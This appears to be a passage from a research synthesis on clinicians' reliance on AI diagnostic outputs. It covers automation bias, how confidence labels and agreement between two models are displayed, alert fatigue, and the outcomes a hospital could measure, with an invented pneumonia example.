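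A wrong AI answer can change treatment even when the doctor reads the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents assessed breast images alongside misleading AI risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they categorized correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI estimate.

### Novices and experts

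Less experienced clinicians generally seem more likely to follow a wrong answer. In the mammography experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but were still wrong more than half the time. In the respiratory failure study, wrong predictions reduced accuracy by 6 percentage points among physicians and 21 among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have shorter training. Withholding those predictions recovered 4 and 15 points respectively, but the study was too small to test the difference between the groups.

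Part of the difference may come from how people use the software. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) recorded 16 kidney and obstetrics clinicians using an AI tool and found that senior clinicians checked its output much more actively. Across the group, the tool increased clinicians' confidence but didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

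Experience isn't a reliable safeguard, however. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data in which neither radiologists' characteristics nor their unaided performance predicted how AI help would affect them. Less expert doctors may also have more to gain from good advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* notes that the radiologists in its study were already so accurate that advice had little room to help them. Hiding the label from junior doctors would therefore protect them from errors the models share but also take away correct answers they need.

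### Do clinicians understand agreement as a probability?

When a screen shows "both models agree", a doctor has to judge how much more likely the answer is to be right. No experiment seems to have asked clinicians to do this. The closest test is the one in which radiologists double-counted evidence from an X-ray, which suggests that clinicians would overestimate how much agreement should raise their confidence.

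Suppose the breathless woman's doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 70% from her symptoms and blood results. According to the label, 81% of similar patients had pneumonia when both models predicted it. Combining the two figures as if they were independent, starting from even odds, gives about 91%. But both models used the same symptoms and blood results as the doctor, so the true probability may be close to 81%. If the doctor also counts the models as two separate opinions, the estimate will be even higher than 91%.

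Agreement with the software can also raise a doctor's confidence without changing the decision. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of sepsis treatment decisions, clinicians most often expressed agreement with AI information when it matched a plan they already had, and several found the match reassuring. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that after seeing AI output, radiology residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of mammogram readings but their BI-RADS category in only 9.7%. Confidence rose much more often than it fell. The study had no comparison with a second reading without AI, which might have had some of the same effect. If two models and a doctor all mistake heart failure for pneumonia, this reassurance makes the mistake harder to correct.

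### Which display to use

A binary label is quick to read but doesn't show how often it is wrong. "High confidence" could mean 99% or 81% accuracy, and the doctor may assume the higher figure.

A percentage is more precise, but Gray and colleagues note that people often misunderstand it when it is given alone. For example, if a sleep apnoea tool gives a patient a 31% risk, that could mean that 31% of similar patients have the condition, that this patient has it on 31% of nights, or that it affects 31% of their sleep. They recommend natural frequencies, such as "31 of 100 similar patients", though these also describe a group and don't show what is best for one patient.

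Evidence is mixed on whether showing percentages improves decisions. RSNA, a North American radiology society, reports Dratsch's suggestion that showing probabilities could reduce automation bias. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites medical research by Tschandl and colleagues in which advice with confidence scores led to more accurate diagnoses than advice without them. But in an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists saw probabilities throughout and still did worse when the probabilities were uncertain.

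The effect of telling clinicians that the models disagree is untested. The closest evidence is on hedged wording, such as "I'm not sure, but". *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept an answer, but no more accurate. They became warier of right and wrong answers alike. Telling a doctor only that the models disagree could easily have the same effect, because it doesn't help the doctor tell which answer is wrong.

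Showing both answers side by side gives clinicians more information, but no experiment seems to have tested this either. Clinicians tend to be reassured by a matching answer, so they may pick whichever answer fits their first impression and feel that a model has confirmed it.

Explaining why an output is uncertain has had disappointing results so far, although it sounds more helpful because a reason such as "no recent blood test" shows the doctor what to do next. Such explanations had mixed effects on the five blood-cell experts' confidence in wrong predictions that had a low uncertainty score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people in which explaining an AI system's uncertainty changed neither their confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the system. They were more confident when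 the system's stated certainty was high.

Research on explanations in general is more encouraging, although most of it is about why a model gave an answer, not why the answer might be wrong. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, found better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found improvement in 5 of 13 studies, no effect in 6 and worse performance in 2. Trust is a poor substitute for measured performance. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* describes an experiment that showed pathologists which parts of an image the software had high or low confidence in. About 70% said they trusted the software more, which would be bad if it was wrong.

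The display can also prompt physicians to judge the AI system's reliability. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested this with 10 physicians in Japan and compared them with 10 others. The prompted physicians judged correctly whether to trust the system in 61.5% of cases, but their diagnoses were no more accurate than the comparison group's (41.5% against 46%).

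Another option is to make clinicians commit to an opinion before they see the label. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared clinicians who used AI as a first opinion with clinicians who used it as a second opinion. The first-opinion group scored 85%, the second-opinion group 82%, and clinicians without AI 75%. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the first-opinion group did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps. However, the AI system scored 87% by itself, so any arrangement that gave it more influence was likely to raise scores. The result might reverse in cases where both models make the same error, because the software is then always wrong.

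When the two models disagree, the best guess from this evidence is that the system should show the prediction's accuracy as a frequency and recommend a next step, for example "In 100 similar cases, this prediction was right in 59. Get a chest X-ray before deciding." This message avoids a bare percentage and gives the doctor a way to resolve the doubt. A hospital would need to test it against giving the guideline advice alone, because the frequency may add nothing.

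### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see too many unhelpful warnings may stop responding to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. The display experiments can't show how quickly this happens because clinicians saw only six cases with AI in Jabbour and colleagues' study and 40 images with it in Rezaeian and colleagues' study. A doctor using an agreement gate might see that many warnings in a few days.

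There is good reason to expect doctors to tire of the warnings. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of an AI system's answers depended more on its observed accuracy than on its stated confidence. In the invented example, 120 of the gate's 200 warnings are false alarms. A doctor who investigates the warnings will find that the flagged predictions were right three times in five, and may reasonably start following them without checking.

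Nurses in San Diego answered nearly all of COMPOSER's sepsis alerts, but they received few. At 200 predictions a day, a gate with 83% coverage would produce about 1,000 warnings a month, more than four times as many as COMPOSER did, so the hospital can't assume staff would answer them as reliably. It should compare how often doctors follow the fallback advice in the first and sixth months. If the rate falls while the warnings stay as accurate, fatigue is a likely cause.

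### What a hospital should record

The main measure compares the accuracy of clinicians using the system with that of similar clinicians working without it, separately for each confidence label. Patients or shifts should be randomly assigned to have the system or not, because doctors who choose to use it may differ from those who don't. The table shows what such a report might look like, using the earlier estimates for the 1,000 invented patients.

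| Label | Patients | Clinicians without the system | Clinicians with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 800 | 79% right | 84% right |
| Low confidence, answer withheld | 200 | 74% right | 74% right |
| Shared errors only (part of the high-confidence group) | 40 | 66% right | 56% right |

The first row looks like a success and hides the harm in the last one. The hospital therefore needs to split the high-confidence group by whether the prediction was right, which means following up patients on whom the models agreed. It should also record:

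- **Missed conditions and false diagnoses separately, along with treatment.** Withholding predictions hardly changed overall diagnostic accuracy in the respiratory failure study, but more patients went without treatment they needed.
- **Changes of mind in both directions.** In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI help corrected 4.1% of the residents' diagnoses and spoiled 1.5%. The net gain of 2.6 points would have hidden the second figure.
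- **Override rates for right and wrong predictions.** A low override rate is good only if the predictions are right.
- **Time spent, extra tests and requests for help under each label.** These show whether doctors check more after a warning and relax after a high-confidence label.
- **How often the system was uncertain, and what clinicians did next.** *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media* recommends recording both, along with any errors that the AI system introduces.

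Doctors' diagnoses must be scored against a source that doesn't share the models' mistakes. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students looked for arthritis on knee X-rays with and without an AI system. Their accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI help when their answers were scored against the public database's labels, which had also been used to train the system. It rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance, when they were scored against a separate panel of radiologists on the images the panel considered clear. If a hospital used its miscoded pneumonia records as the answer key, doctors who accepted the models' shared error would count as correct.

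Shared errors are too rare to study easily during ordinary care. To reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 66% to 56%, a hospital would need about 370 shared errors in each group. At 40 shared errors per 1,000 patients, it would need more than 18,000 patients in total. A reader study with past cases is more practical because the hospital can include shared errors it has already found. It should mix them with enough correct predictions that clinicians don't become unusually suspicious, and randomly vary whether each case carries the high-confidence label. The study would measure how much the label itself adds to the harm of a wrong answer, which existing experiments have not measured.
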